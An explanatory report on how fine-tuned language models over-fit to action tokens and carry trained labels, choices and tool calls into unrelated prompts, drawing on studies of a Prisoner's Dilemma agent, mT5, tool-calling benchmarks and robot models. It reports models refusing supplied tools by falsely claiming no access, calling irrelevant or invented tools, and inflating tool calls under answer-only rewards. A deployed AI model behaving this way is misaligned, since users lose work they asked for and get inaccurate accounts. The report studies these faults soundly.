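# Over-fitting to action tokens in fine-tuned language models, and its spillover into other prompts

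## What does it mean for a model to over-fit to its action tokens?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further for a narrower job. In some jobs, every acceptable answer is one of a few fixed strings, such as a class label, a robot command, the name of a tool, or a bare code like "action1". A short string that stands for a choice in this way is an *action token*. A fine-tuned model can over-fit to its action tokens by continuing to produce them in reply to prompts outside the job, or by applying the pattern of choices it learned with them to other choices.

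Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small chat model, Google's Gemma2-2b-it, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other. The prompt never named the game. It contained a table of points, a line about the previous round, an instruction to choose "action1" or "action2" without explaining why, and finally the words "Your answer:". Suppose someone then sends the trained model a prompt with the same layout, but about trains. It contains a small table of train times, a line about last week's journey, a request to name the faster train without explanation, and the words "Your answer:". A reply of "action2" would be an obvious failure. The model could also fail less obviously, by naming whichever train appears where the rewarded action used to be in the table.

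One deployed model often serves many kinds of prompt, so a fault from training for one task can appear in all the others. A stray "action2" in a travel answer is easy to catch, but a carried-over answer is harder to catch when the prompt asks for a choice, because it looks just like a deliberate one. Downstream software may then act on it.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. What this report calls an action token can span several of these. For example, "action1" is two tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, presumably the word and the digit. The network computes a *hidden state* for each position in the text, a long vector that successive layers refine. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows this process in a twelve-layer model by printing the words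 that would score highest if the network stopped at a given layer.

The last hidden state, $h$, passes through what Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as a final linear projection onto the vocabulary. In effect each token $v$ has its own vector $w_v$, and the product $z_v = w_v \cdot h$ is that token's score, or *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

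$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over every token $u$ in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then takes the likeliest token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next position.

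The probabilities sum to one, so the others lose any probability that one token gains. Because the formula is exponential, adding $c$ to one logit multiplies that token's odds by $e^c$. If a token has a probability of one in a thousand, raising its logit by only 7 makes it slightly more likely than not, so a shift in the logits can change the model's answer.

Before the model processes the user's text, software wraps it in a *chat template*, a set of markers showing where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from the user, the assistant or the "system" (the operator's standing instructions). The last marker opens the model's turn, and the reply starts right after it. Lambert notes that every stage of training after the initial one relies on this formatting. A game prompt and a request for a recipe therefore share some tokens, including those just before the reply. The template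 is one part of the *prompt format*, which covers everything about a prompt except its subject: delimiters, layout, answer instruction, length and the expected kind of answer. The train question above has nearly the same format as the game prompt but a different subject.

### What fine-tuning changes

Two kinds of training matter here, and both start from a *base model*. Here, that term means the model before the fine-tuning in question, even if it could already follow instructions.

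*Supervised fine-tuning* uses pairs of a prompt $x$ and a correct answer $y$. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$, so as to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is small when the model gives each token $y_t$ of the correct answer a high probability, given the prompt and the answer so far. Developers normally leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce responses and does not learn to predict users' questions. With an essay for an answer, the loss spreads over hundreds of different tokens. With "True" or "False" for an answer, nearly all of it falls on the same few tokens at the same spot.

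*Reinforcement learning* dispenses with the correct answer. The model produces an answer of its own, a reward function gives it a number, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Tennant and colleagues worked this way: the reward depended on the move the model chose, and any output other than the two permitted strings earned a penalty. Training for reward alone can push a model into strange text, so trainers usually add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a frozen reference model, often the base model itself. With $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity in the reference model, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the goal as

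$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \big]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $D$ the collection of training prompts and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence itself is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL penalty is zero when the trained model and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows quickly when the trained model gives high probability to answers that were unlikely under the reference model. In practice trainers estimate it token by token, as $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-probabilities. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 1% and the trained model gives it 90%, each use of that token adds $\beta \log 90$, or about $4.5\beta$, to the penalty.

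The subscript $x \sim D$ means that the penalty is averaged over the training prompts. If all of those prompts are games, the penalty limits how far the model drifts on games but does not directly limit changes in how it answers a question about trains.

Either kind of training can update all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them. The commonest small addition is the *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices, so that a layer receiving an input vector $a$ computes

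$$W_0 a + BAa$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, and $r$ is small. For a square matrix 12,288 numbers on a side, the size that Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, an adapter with $r = 4$ has about 98,000 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has 151 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first, and an operator who removes it later gets the old model back. While the adapter is attached, the term $BAa$ enters the calculation for every prompt, because all prompts run through the same weights. The adapter's small size does not by itself confine the change to the prompts that produced it, and nothing else described so far does either.

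### Why a good test score can hide it

In textbook over-fitting, a model memorizes its training examples, and its accuracy on them keeps rising while its accuracy on held-out examples falls. Lambert stresses that both figures measure performance on the same task, using different portions of the data. The usual precaution is therefore to keep some examples out of training and stop when the model's score on them begins to fall.

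A model can do well on held-out examples of its fine-tuning task and still have over-fitted to its action tokens. *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter mT5 model to judge whether one sentence followed from another and reply "True" or "False". The model became more accurate at this task, but after 300 training steps it also replied "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, even though each prompt included a worked example. The paper calls the cause *format specialization*, meaning that the model over-fits to the output format of its fine-tuning task. Testing on held-out sentence pairs could not have revealed this problem, because "True" and "False" are the only correct answers to them.

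"Over-fitting" is used here in a looser sense, which Lambert also uses: training on data too narrow for the model's later uses. The model can still generalize to new examples of its task. This differs from *over-optimization*, where a model drives up a reward that only approximates what its designers wanted. Here the reward or the labels may be exactly right on every training prompt, and the problem arises on prompts that training left out.

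### Two kinds of spillover, and two things that resemble them

Suppose a developer has trained a model on game prompts like those above until it reliably gives "action1", which means cooperating in those games. Four invented exchanges show what may happen next.

*Token spillover* occurs when a fine-tuned model uses its trained tokens to reply to a prompt that neither lists nor calls for them. For example, the model might reply "action1" to the prompt "Name the capital of Peru. Do not explain. Your answer:". If the base model answers "Lima", even one such reply is good evidence that the fine-tuning caused it.

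*Choice spillover* is harder to see, because the reply need not contain any trained token. The model applies a learned preference to a prompt that offers a choice but lacks the features that justified the preference in training. For example, given the prompt "Choose folder3 or folder4 for the backup. Your answer:", the model replies "folder3". It gives the same answer on 95 of 100 repeats with the two names in shuffled order, although the base model divides its answers about evenly. The preference was justified in training by a table of points, which this prompt lacks, and the model may be choosing the lower number. In other cases the preference might be for a particular string, a position on the page, or a meaning such as "the friendlier option".

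If a model answers the prompt "Choose action3 or action4. Your answer:" with "action4", that is *plain obedience*. The reply is a *legal answer*, meaning that it consists of exactly one of the action tokens the prompt allows. Its resemblance to "action1" isn't evidence of over-fitting, because the prompt supplied the string. Models do this without special training. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks whether a review is positive or negative, lists the choices as (P) and (N), and ends with an opening bracket, so that one of those two letters is the natural continuation.

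*Wanted generalization* is what the developer hoped for. Suppose a prompt describes two neighbours who share a well, sets out what each gains if they ration the water or take all they can, and offers the answers "ration" and "take". The model replies "ration". As in choice spillover, it has carried something over from its training, but here cooperation is the right answer for the same reason it was in training. In a simpler example, Wang and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on English-to-French translation with a modified training procedure improved its translation between other pairs of languages.

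A single reply often fits more than one of these descriptions. If the prompt offers "action3" and "action4" and the model answers "action3", the reply follows the required format, but the preference for "action3" may still be spillover. So it helps to record separately how often the model gives a legal answer and how it divides its legal answers between the options, and to compare both with the base model's results. More legal answers after fine-tuning may only mean that the model now follows answer instructions better. If the fine-tuned model favors one option on prompts that give no reason to, and the base model does not, that suggests choice spillover.

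Whether a trained model's behavior counts as choice spillover or wanted generalization depends partly on what the developer meant to teach. For example, a prompt might mention another player and offer two labelled moves, but list no points for them. If the labels are "help" and "refuse" and the model always answers "help", a developer who wanted a generally cooperative model will count that as success, but one who wanted a model that weighs the payoffs will not. If the labels are "action3" and "action4" and the model always answers "action3", neither developer has much reason to call that a success, because nothing in the prompt makes "action3" the cooperative move.

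## What happened when a model was trained to answer only "action1" or "action2"?

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it to answer "action1" or "action2" in a game. They then told it to choose "action3" or "action4", and gave it no points and no reason to prefer either. They wanted to know whether the model had "overfit" to its action tokens and would output them in situations with no moral content, as they explain in the slides for a conference talk about the work (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025).

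This was a side check. The study mainly tested whether rewarding a model for moral conduct in one game would lead it to act morally in other games. Those main tests are also relevant to over-fitting, because a model that has learned to cooperate will often give the same answer as one that has learned to favor a label.

### The training game

In the prompt's table of points, two players who both cooperated earned 3 each, and two who both defected, or betrayed each other, earned 1 each. If only one defected, that player earned 4 and the other got 0. In the core runs, "action1" meant cooperating and "action2" meant defecting, but the prompt used neither verb. The researchers wanted the model to make a decision rather than recall stock answers about the Prisoner's Dilemma from its earlier training, so they chose labels that are rather uncommon and should have no link with that game.

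The prompt also asked what the model would do to get the highest possible score. The researchers kept this question even when they were rewarding something other than the model's own score, so some of the training taught the model to ignore what the prompt asked.

Each model trained for 1,000 episodes of five rounds, so it gave only about 5,000 answers during training. Each episode began with a randomly chosen previous round, and the model learned from the results after playing its five rounds. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that keeps each update small. The model usually played against Tit-for-Tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. In other runs, the opponent moved at random, always cooperated, always defected, or was a second language model in training. The researchers repeated the training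 with five random seeds.

The researchers trained a rank-64 low-rank adapter on all the model's linear layers. The strength of the KL penalty started at 0.2 and adjusted automatically during training. They cut each reply to two tokens, just enough for "action1". Any illegal answer received a reward of −6, while the worst legal move in the game earned 0 points.

*Constrained generation* would have guaranteed legal answers by setting the probability of every token except the permitted ones to zero. Tennant and colleagues rejected this as too restrictive, partly because a model with a restricted output might hide undesirable behavior. Without it, the model had to learn to answer with only the two strings, and what it learned stayed in the adapter after the game ended.

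### What the rewards taught

Two of the study's four basic rewards draw on schools of moral philosophy: deontological ethics, which judges an act by whether it follows a rule, and utilitarianism, which judges it by everyone's total welfare.

| Reward | What a legal answer earned | Behavior learned against Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|
| Game | The model's own points | Defected |
| Deontological | A fixed penalty for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never broke the rule, and came to prefer cooperating in general |
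| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | Cooperated |
| Game + Deontological | The model's own points, less the same penalty where it applied | Split its moves about evenly, but avoided defecting against a cooperator |

In any single round, a model can maximize three of these rewards without reading the prompt. Under the Utilitarian reward, "action1" is always best because cooperating raises the joint total by 2, from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the opponent defects. Under the Game reward, "action2" is best in any single round because defecting always earns the model one extra point. Steady cooperation would earn more over many rounds against Tit-for-Tat, but the trained model settled on defection. Under the Deontological reward, "action1" never incurs the penalty. Only the combined reward gave the model a good reason to check the previous round.

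Even before it saw any new prompts, the Deontological model preferred "action1", cooperation, more broadly than its reward required. When the opponent had just defected, both moves earned 0, yet the model still came to prefer cooperating. The Tit-for-Tat opponent may have contributed, because it answers cooperation with cooperation. A model that has begun to cooperate therefore rarely faces defection and has little chance to learn a separate response to it.

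Two more training runs used the Game reward for 500 episodes and then a moral reward for another 500. The models partly unlearned their selfish play, and in the later tests they behaved much like models trained on a moral reward throughout. The researchers also trained a selfish model with the labels swapped, so that "action2" meant cooperating. It cooperated slightly more at first, but learning then followed the same course as before. So the model had no strong initial bias toward either string, and any later bias came from the reward.

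### New labels and new games

For the main tests, Tennant and colleagues renamed the moves "action3" (cooperate) and "action4" (defect). They had the trained models play five games, changing only the table of points in the prompt. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Another was Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players. The other three, Stag Hunt, Bach or Stravinsky, and Defective Coordination, are coordination games, in which the players do well only if their moves fit together. They measured *regret*, the gap between the moral reward a model earned and the most it could have earned, and averaged it over 50 test games and the five seeds.

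The trained models carried their behavior over to the new labels, "action3" and "action4", so they had evidently learned something more general than to favor the exact strings "action1" and "action2". Raising the scores of those two strings alone would not have given the models a consistent way to choose between the new labels.

The Utilitarian model cooperated almost always, regardless of the opponent's last move or the points on offer. It therefore did badly in games where the best joint result required defecting, especially Defective Coordination. A model that had learned to seek the greatest total would have defected there. The researchers suggest that the model learned a bias towards cooperating because cooperating had always been right in training. They add that it may be unable to take the previous move into account.

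Both of those explanations hold only if the model was choosing cooperation. But "action3" was also the lower-numbered label, and in the standard layout it came first in the table. A model that always answered "action3" for either of those reasons would produce the same record even if it had no concept of cooperation.

The same doubt applies to one of the study's main conclusions, Tennant and colleagues' claim that rule-based policies generalize better to new games than utilitarian ones. Part of that advantage may come from how easy the rule is to satisfy. A player who cooperates in every round can never break a rule against defecting, whatever the payoffs are, so a model that mechanically repeats the cooperative label gets a perfect score. The Utilitarian model had about as little regret under the rule as the Deontological one, which the researchers attribute to constant cooperation being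 a safe strategy. Low regret is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rule.

### The selfish model that looked moral

The researchers also ran the five games with the original labels, in two versions. In the first, "action1" and "action2" meant what they had meant in training. The second, a *meaning-swap test*, kept the trained tokens but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" stood for cooperating.

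When the meanings of "action1" and "action2" were swapped, the selfish model appeared moral because it still played "action2", as it had learned to do, and "action2" was now the cooperative move.

This test gives the study's clearest evidence of over-fitting to a token, because choosing by points and choosing by label lead to opposite answers. In the other tests, they lead to the same answer or to answers that are hard to tell apart. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that chose by its own points would have switched to "action1" when the table changed. The selfish model did not switch, although the prompt included the table and asked for the highest score. Its answer was valid, but the reason for preferring that answer no longer applied, which makes this a case of choice spillover, as defined earlier.

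The result also shows that a moral score can mislead when the tester does not vary the labels, because the same habit gave the model a bad score in one version and a good score in the other.

The models also chose consistently between "action3" and "action4", though neither had ever earned a reward in training, so attachment to particular strings does not explain all the results. A more plausible reading is that training left the selfish model with a strong tendency to choose "action2" itself, plus some looser habit that guides its choice when "action2" is not an option.

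### Rearranged tables and reworded games

Two further sets of tests varied the prompt while keeping the new labels. In one, Tennant and colleagues rearranged the payoff table in four ways. This can detect a model that picks whichever label is in a certain place in the table, but not one that picks the lower number, because "action3" meant cooperating in all four arrangements. A condition with "action4" as the cooperative move would have distinguished picking the lower number from choosing to cooperate, but none of the charted tests with new labels includes one.

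A simpler position habit, repeating whichever label the model read first, is easier to rule out. The researchers shuffled the order in which each prompt's sentences mentioned the two labels, so this habit would have split the answers about evenly rather than produce a steady preference for "action3".

The other set used four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

- the original training layout, with its table of points;
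- a less structured description that still gave the points;
- a similar situation with no points at all;
- a prompt that named the Prisoner's Dilemma and left the model to assume the usual points.

These versions test how much the learned play depends on the layout of the training prompt. They are less useful for testing whether it carries over to unrelated requests, because each still describes the dilemma that the model trained on. In their talk, Tennant and colleagues say that training on more varied prompts and games could improve both robustness and generalization.

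*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) argues that the study's test games are too similar to the training game, and its training too long, to prove that the model generalized. This criticism is reasonable, since all five games used the same prompt with only the labels and numbers changed, and a model could do well on several of them by always giving one answer. But the similarity also makes the failures more informative, because if a model ignores the table in a prompt laid out exactly like its training prompt, an unfamiliar format can't be the reason.

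An and Du also object that the training was based only on the final answer, not the reasoning. Gemma had no room to write out any reasoning, so its output could not show whether it had used the table. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead describes training GPT-4o for a related game on answers that spelled out the reasoning step by step.

### Three prompts with no payoffs

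The check for over-fitting to the action tokens used three short prompts, all of which offered "action3" and "action4" without mentioning points.

- *Action-only* instructed the model to choose one of the two labels in the exact format, without explaining its reasoning, and ended with "Your answer:".
- *Action+Game* began by telling the model that it was playing a game with another agent, and asked what action it would take.
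- *Action+Game+State* added that the two had played before, and gave the other agent's last move, for example "action3".

These prompts are very similar in format to the training prompt. Nearly every sentence comes from it with the labels changed, including the instruction just before the answer. Tennant and colleagues call the prompts unrelated to the training, which is true in the sense that nothing moral is at stake, because the model can't tell who gains or loses from either action.

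When the prompt mentioned a game, most of the models gave a legal answer more than 80% of the time. This alone is weak evidence of over-fitting, since a model that was simply following instructions would do the same.

Mentioning a game made more difference than it should have if the models were only following the instruction, since the Action-only prompt requires a legal answer just as firmly as the other two. The word "game" may have acted as a cue that recalled the training prompt. However, the Action+Game prompt also includes a direct question about what the model would do, which might draw a proper answer from any model, trained or not. A prompt with the question but no mention of a game would have shown which explanation was right.

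### Values, order or the lower number?

The split of legal answers between the two labels is more informative than the number of legal answers. Tennant and colleagues consider three explanations for the models' preferences. The models may have carried over the values they learned in training. They may have matched the new labels to the old ones in order, treating "action3" as "action1" and "action4" as "action2". Or they may have picked the label with the lower number.

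The three accounts lead to different expectations, although the paper does not set them out in this way:

| If the model ... | Model trained to cooperate, Action-only | Selfish model, Action-only | Effect of the other agent's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| carried over its values | No preference | No preference | Possible, if the model learned to respond to such moves |
| matched new labels to old ones in order | "action3" | "action4" | Possible, since "action3" would count as cooperating |
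| always picked the lower number | "action3" | "action3" | None |

Values alone poorly explain any preference on the Action-only prompt. Neither label is inherently more cooperative, so a cooperative model has no reason to prefer either unless it first identifies "action3" as the cooperative one, which would require something like matching the old labels to the new. The tests with payoff tables further weaken the explanation based on values. The Utilitarian model kept cooperating where its supposed value favored defecting, and the selfish model kept choosing "action2" when "action1" would have earned it more.

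Matching by order and picking the lower number both fit the results from the five games, because the cooperative models' habit and the lower number always pointed to "action3". Only the selfish Game model's answers could distinguish the two explanations. On the Action-only prompt, it should lean towards "action4" if it matched labels by order, or towards "action3" if all the models just pick the lower number. However, the paper's text lists the Game model on both sides of the Action-only result, so the written account is unclear on this case.

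Even with a clear result, the selfish model might have learned in training to pick the higher number, since "action2" was the higher of its two labels. This would produce the same answers as matching labels by order. Distinguishing the two habits would require labels with no numerical order, such as two colors.

The researchers also used the prompt that reports the other agent's last move to measure how often each model copied that move, and compared this with the rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the reported moves are evenly split, a model that always answers "action3" will match them half the time by chance. Copying well above that rate would show that the model was using the information in the prompt, which a fixed preference for one label cannot explain. But it would not prove that the model had carried over a moral value, because language models also tend to repeat strings that have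 just appeared in the prompt.

### What these prompts could not detect

The paper's Section 5.2 and Appendix 8.8 are inconsistent about whether the three prompts used the action tokens from training. The discussion above uses "action3" and "action4", as do the printed prompts and the key to the chart of results. The labels matter because a preference for "action1" could come from the model having been rewarded thousands of times for producing that string, as in the meaning-swap test, while a preference for "action3" would require one of the looser explanations.

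The experiment largely cannot detect token spillover. The clearest sign would be a model that answered "action1" when the prompt offered only "action3" and "action4". But the results chart sorts answers into "action3", "action4" and "other", so that answer would count as "other", along with refusals and the first words of a sentence. A high share of "other" could therefore mean severe over-fitting or none at all.

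All the published results come from one model with about two billion parameters. Tennant and colleagues chose a small model because many practical agents will have to run cheaply on individual devices. The experiment doesn't show whether a larger model would separate the game from other requests more cleanly. According to the slides, Tennant and colleagues also tried the smaller GPT2-small and other pairs of labels, such as "A" and "B", "0" and "1", and random strings up to seven tokens long. These could have shown how much the preferences depend on numbered names, but the published tests cover only models trained on "action1" and "action2".

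The study's most important gap is that every test prompt listed two actions and told the model to choose one. The researchers never asked the trained models an ordinary question, such as what the capital of Peru is or which of two trains is faster. The study therefore gives good evidence that a learned preference can persist after the reason for it is gone, but almost none on whether the models answer "action1" when the prompt doesn't ask for an action.

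## Where else do trained tokens turn up in answers that do not call for them?

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an mT5 model to answer "True" or "False", then gave it ordinary requests and counted how often it answered with one of those labels anyway. Their counts are still the clearest measurement of token spillover.

### "True" in place of a translation

The labels replaced translations as well as the trivia answers described earlier. After 500 training steps, the model answered more than 99% of English-to-German translation prompts with "True" or "False". One summarization prompt concerned a race that Lewis Hamilton won in Italy. The model wrote a sentence that put the win at the British Grand Prix before fine-tuning, and wrote only "True" afterwards.

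Wang and colleagues also scored the model on eight other tasks before and after fine-tuning. The figures below are for prompts with four worked examples. BLEU and ROUGE-2 measure how much a text overlaps with a reference text, and the maximum for every score is 100.

| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (does one statement follow from another?) | Accuracy | 51.79 | 82.14 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | Accuracy | 49.69 | 50.16 |
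| TriviaQA | Exact match | 19.02 | 0.11 |
| Web Questions | Exact match | 13.04 | 0.05 |
| English-to-German translation | BLEU | 8.83 | 0.00 |
| English-to-Romanian translation | BLEU | 3.92 | 0.00 |
| XSum summaries | ROUGE-2 | 2.35 | 0.00 |
| WikiLingua summaries | ROUGE-2 | 1.33 | 0.00 |

Scores fell to almost nothing on the six tasks that needed some other kind of answer, but not on CB and WiC, which share the training task's label format. The score on CB rose by 30 points, which looks like wanted generalization because its questions are of the same kind as the training task's. The steady score on WiC is less reassuring because the model started at about 50%, the score expected from guessing on a two-way question, so it had no ability at this task to lose.

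The scores alone would not have established token spillover. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5 on English-to-French translation, where the answers are long and varied, and its English-to-German score fell from 8.83 to 0.18 even though it had not been trained to answer "True" or "False". It may have been writing French, but BLEU scores don't identify the output language. The translation model did retain more of its question-answering ability, scoring 6.15 on Web Questions against 0.05 for the model trained on labels.

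The result may overstate the risk for a modern chat model, because mT5 had not been trained to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues left out FLAN-T5, a related model with that training, because its training had already included their test datasets. The summarization scores also started so low that their fall to zero is weak evidence, but the counts are much harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues compared gradients and concluded that the model learns the output format before it learns the task. Their remedy first trains a small, removable component to learn the format.

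### Calling a tool that does not fit

A *tool call* is structured text that names a function for outside software to run and supplies its arguments. The model normally gets the function's name from a list of available tools in the prompt. Fine-tuning teaches it the syntax around the name and the habit of replying with tool calls.

This makes a needless call harder to classify than answering "True" when asked for a translation. Suppose the prompt lists only a mortgage calculator, and the user asks for something it can't compute. If the model calls it anyway, it is applying a preference for tool calls where no suitable tool justifies one. That fits the definition of choice spillover if the preference came from fine-tuning. If the prompt lists no tools and the model still writes a call, the failure is closer to token spillover.

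The standard test is the irrelevance category of the benchmark described in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Its prompts offer only functions that don't suit the request, and the model passes if it calls none of them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed 19.8% of the time on average, while open-source models failed 37.5% of the time.

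*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for pairing requests with tools at random, because the details of such a request usually don't fit the tool's parameters. It hypothesizes that models call an irrelevant tool more readily when the details do fit.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests closer mismatches between request and tool, such as a request for a student's grades when the only tool retrieves student records. Its main test gave each model four ready-made replies and recorded which one the model gave the highest probability. Llama 3.1 70B preferred a tool call on 1,030 of the 1,295 questions it should have declined, and on 1,009 of the 1,062 questions that left out a detail the tool needed. It seems to have favored calling almost regardless of the request. These figures measure its preference among the four replies, not how often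 it would actually have called a tool.

They also included 258 questions with no tools listed, and here Llama 3.1 70B still preferred a call 57% of the time.

Comparisons between finished models can't establish whether tool training causes these rates. xLAM 7B, a model built for function calling, preferred a call on 314 of the same 1,295 unanswerable questions, far fewer than the general-purpose Llama. Ross and colleagues suspect that public training sets contain too few examples of declining to call. Testing that suspicion requires comparing the same model before and after training.

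### The same models before and after tool training

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) make that comparison in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They fine-tuned four small models with low-rank adapters on a mixture of about 21,000 office-assistant tasks and public tool-use conversations. The table gives the share of BFCL irrelevance prompts on which each model wrongly called a tool.

| Model | Before | After |
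|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.8% | 64.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Falcon3-3B | 65.4% | 65.8% |

Fine-tuning added most of the wrong calls in Qwen3-1.7B and practically none in Falcon3-3B, which over-called from the start. The last column alone doesn't show this difference. The "before" column excludes only the fine-tuning that Kovalenko and Redchych did. It may still include some effect of tool training, since all four models had already been through instruction training.

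The starting figure of 12.5% for Phi-4-mini is a correction, based on a more lenient reading of the model's replies. Under the benchmark's official rules, the same replies counted as declining every irrelevant request. The untuned model also failed every request that needed a call, because it wrote its calls in forms that the official software couldn't read.

Kovalenko and Redchych trace the extra tool calls to a gap in the training data. All 14,999 public conversations in the mixture contained a call, and the office tasks that needed no tool were easy to recognize. A request on the same topic as a listed tool therefore always led to a call in training. When asked for an external rate of return, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B called a tool for the internal rate of return. When asked about a lion's dominant genetic trait, it called a lookup for genetic variants and entered "Lion" as the variant's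 identifier.

The same model had not started calling tools indiscriminately. It correctly made no call in every test where the user only wanted text drafted, such as a short reminder to paste into a chat. Fine-tuning had taught it to treat a matching topic as enough reason to call one. This is choice spillover, which is more selective than mT5 answering everything with "True" or "False".

### A trained refusal in place of a call

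An earlier version of the same training mixture produced the opposite fault. About 780 of its public conversations contained stock refusals, such as a statement that the assistant had no access to the tools it needed. After fine-tuning on this version, Qwen3-4B made no call on 374 of 400 simple requests for which the prompt supplied a suitable function. Before fine-tuning, it had called a function on all 400. In 255 of the 374 failures, it replied that it lacked access to the tool supplied in the prompt.

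Something close to token spillover also happened with a stock refusal, which is a sentence rather than an action token. The training examples paired the refusal with particular requests, but the model also used it to answer requests that plainly called for something else.

Two good scores could have hidden the problem. The model succeeded on over 99% of new office tasks of the kinds it had trained on. Its score on the irrelevance category also rose, from 88.8% to 95.8%, because a model that refuses nearly everything will refuse most irrelevant requests. Kovalenko and Redchych found the problem only when they tested the model on requests outside its training domain that did need a call.

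### Reinforcement learning and invented tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after reinforcement learning on tool use, whereas the models in the experiments above learned from example answers. The researchers wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, such as a question about the current time in a named village, and withheld that tool. The prompt listed either no tools or a single unsuitable one. Another language model judged whether the reply invented a tool or used the unsuitable one.

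| Version of the model | Failures with no tool listed | Failures with an unsuitable tool listed |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason first, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% |

Direct training raised failure rates, which were already high, by about seven to nine percentage points. Training with reasoning raised them far more, and Yin and colleagues argue that the reasoning is mainly responsible. Two of their results are good evidence that over-fitting to tool data can't be the whole explanation. First, reinforcement learning on math problems, with no tools involved, also raised failure rates. Second, turning on Qwen3-8B's optional "thinking" mode, which involves no further training, raised its failure rate on requests with an unsuitable tool from 36.2% to 56.8%.

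The reasoning version also learned its training task much better than the direct version, which complicates the comparison between them. Its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the direct version's reached only 0.28. Some of the reasoning version's extra failures could therefore come from a stronger habit of using tools, whatever role the reasoning played.

Reinforcement learning can also encourage unnecessary calls to working tools. Zeng and colleagues found that when training rewarded only correct final answers, the number of tool-call turns grew by as much as 65%. Over-fitting is not needed to explain this increase, because the reward did not penalize extra calls.

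A low rate of stray calls can also hide a large change in behavior. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) describes an experiment with questions that six models could answer from their own knowledge. Adding an unnecessary tool to the prompt cut the share they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, yet it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so in most trials it neither answered nor called. The experiment did not compare models before and after tool training, so these drops can't be attributed to fine-tuning.

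### Robot models that can no longer answer questions

*Vision-language-action models* begin as models that answer questions about pictures. Developers then train them on recordings of robots at work so that they output movements. Some, such as OpenVLA, write each movement as tokens from the model's vocabulary. Others produce movements with a separate module, so they have no action tokens that could appear in a conversation.

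Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatVLA*, trained a model called DiffusionVLA on robot recordings alone. Its score fell to 0 on all six tests of question answering and general understanding, and they report that it could only "murmur" in reply to questions. Its movements come from a separate module, so the murmuring is poor evidence of token spillover. When they added template-like sentences of reasoning to the robot data, the model kept some of its ability to answer questions.

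OpenVLA is a better candidate because it does write its movements as tokens. In a wider comparison in the same study, it scored 0 on all 13 benchmarks. Several of these, including MMStar, are multiple-choice tests where random guessing would score well above 0. This suggests that OpenVLA was not giving valid answers, though we can't tell from the scores whether it gave robot commands or some other text.

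*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports a similar collapse. Qwen3-VL's score on the POPE benchmark fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after the model was trained on robot data. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, so a model guessing at random would get about half right. The model had probably stopped answering "yes" or "no". However, researchers often score POPE with the F1 measure, which would also be 0 for a model that always said "no".

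The two studies differ on whether mixing in ordinary picture questions helps. Zhou and colleagues found that such a mixture left the smallest loss of the three they tried, while *TwinBrainVLA* reports that an equal mixture did not prevent the damage.

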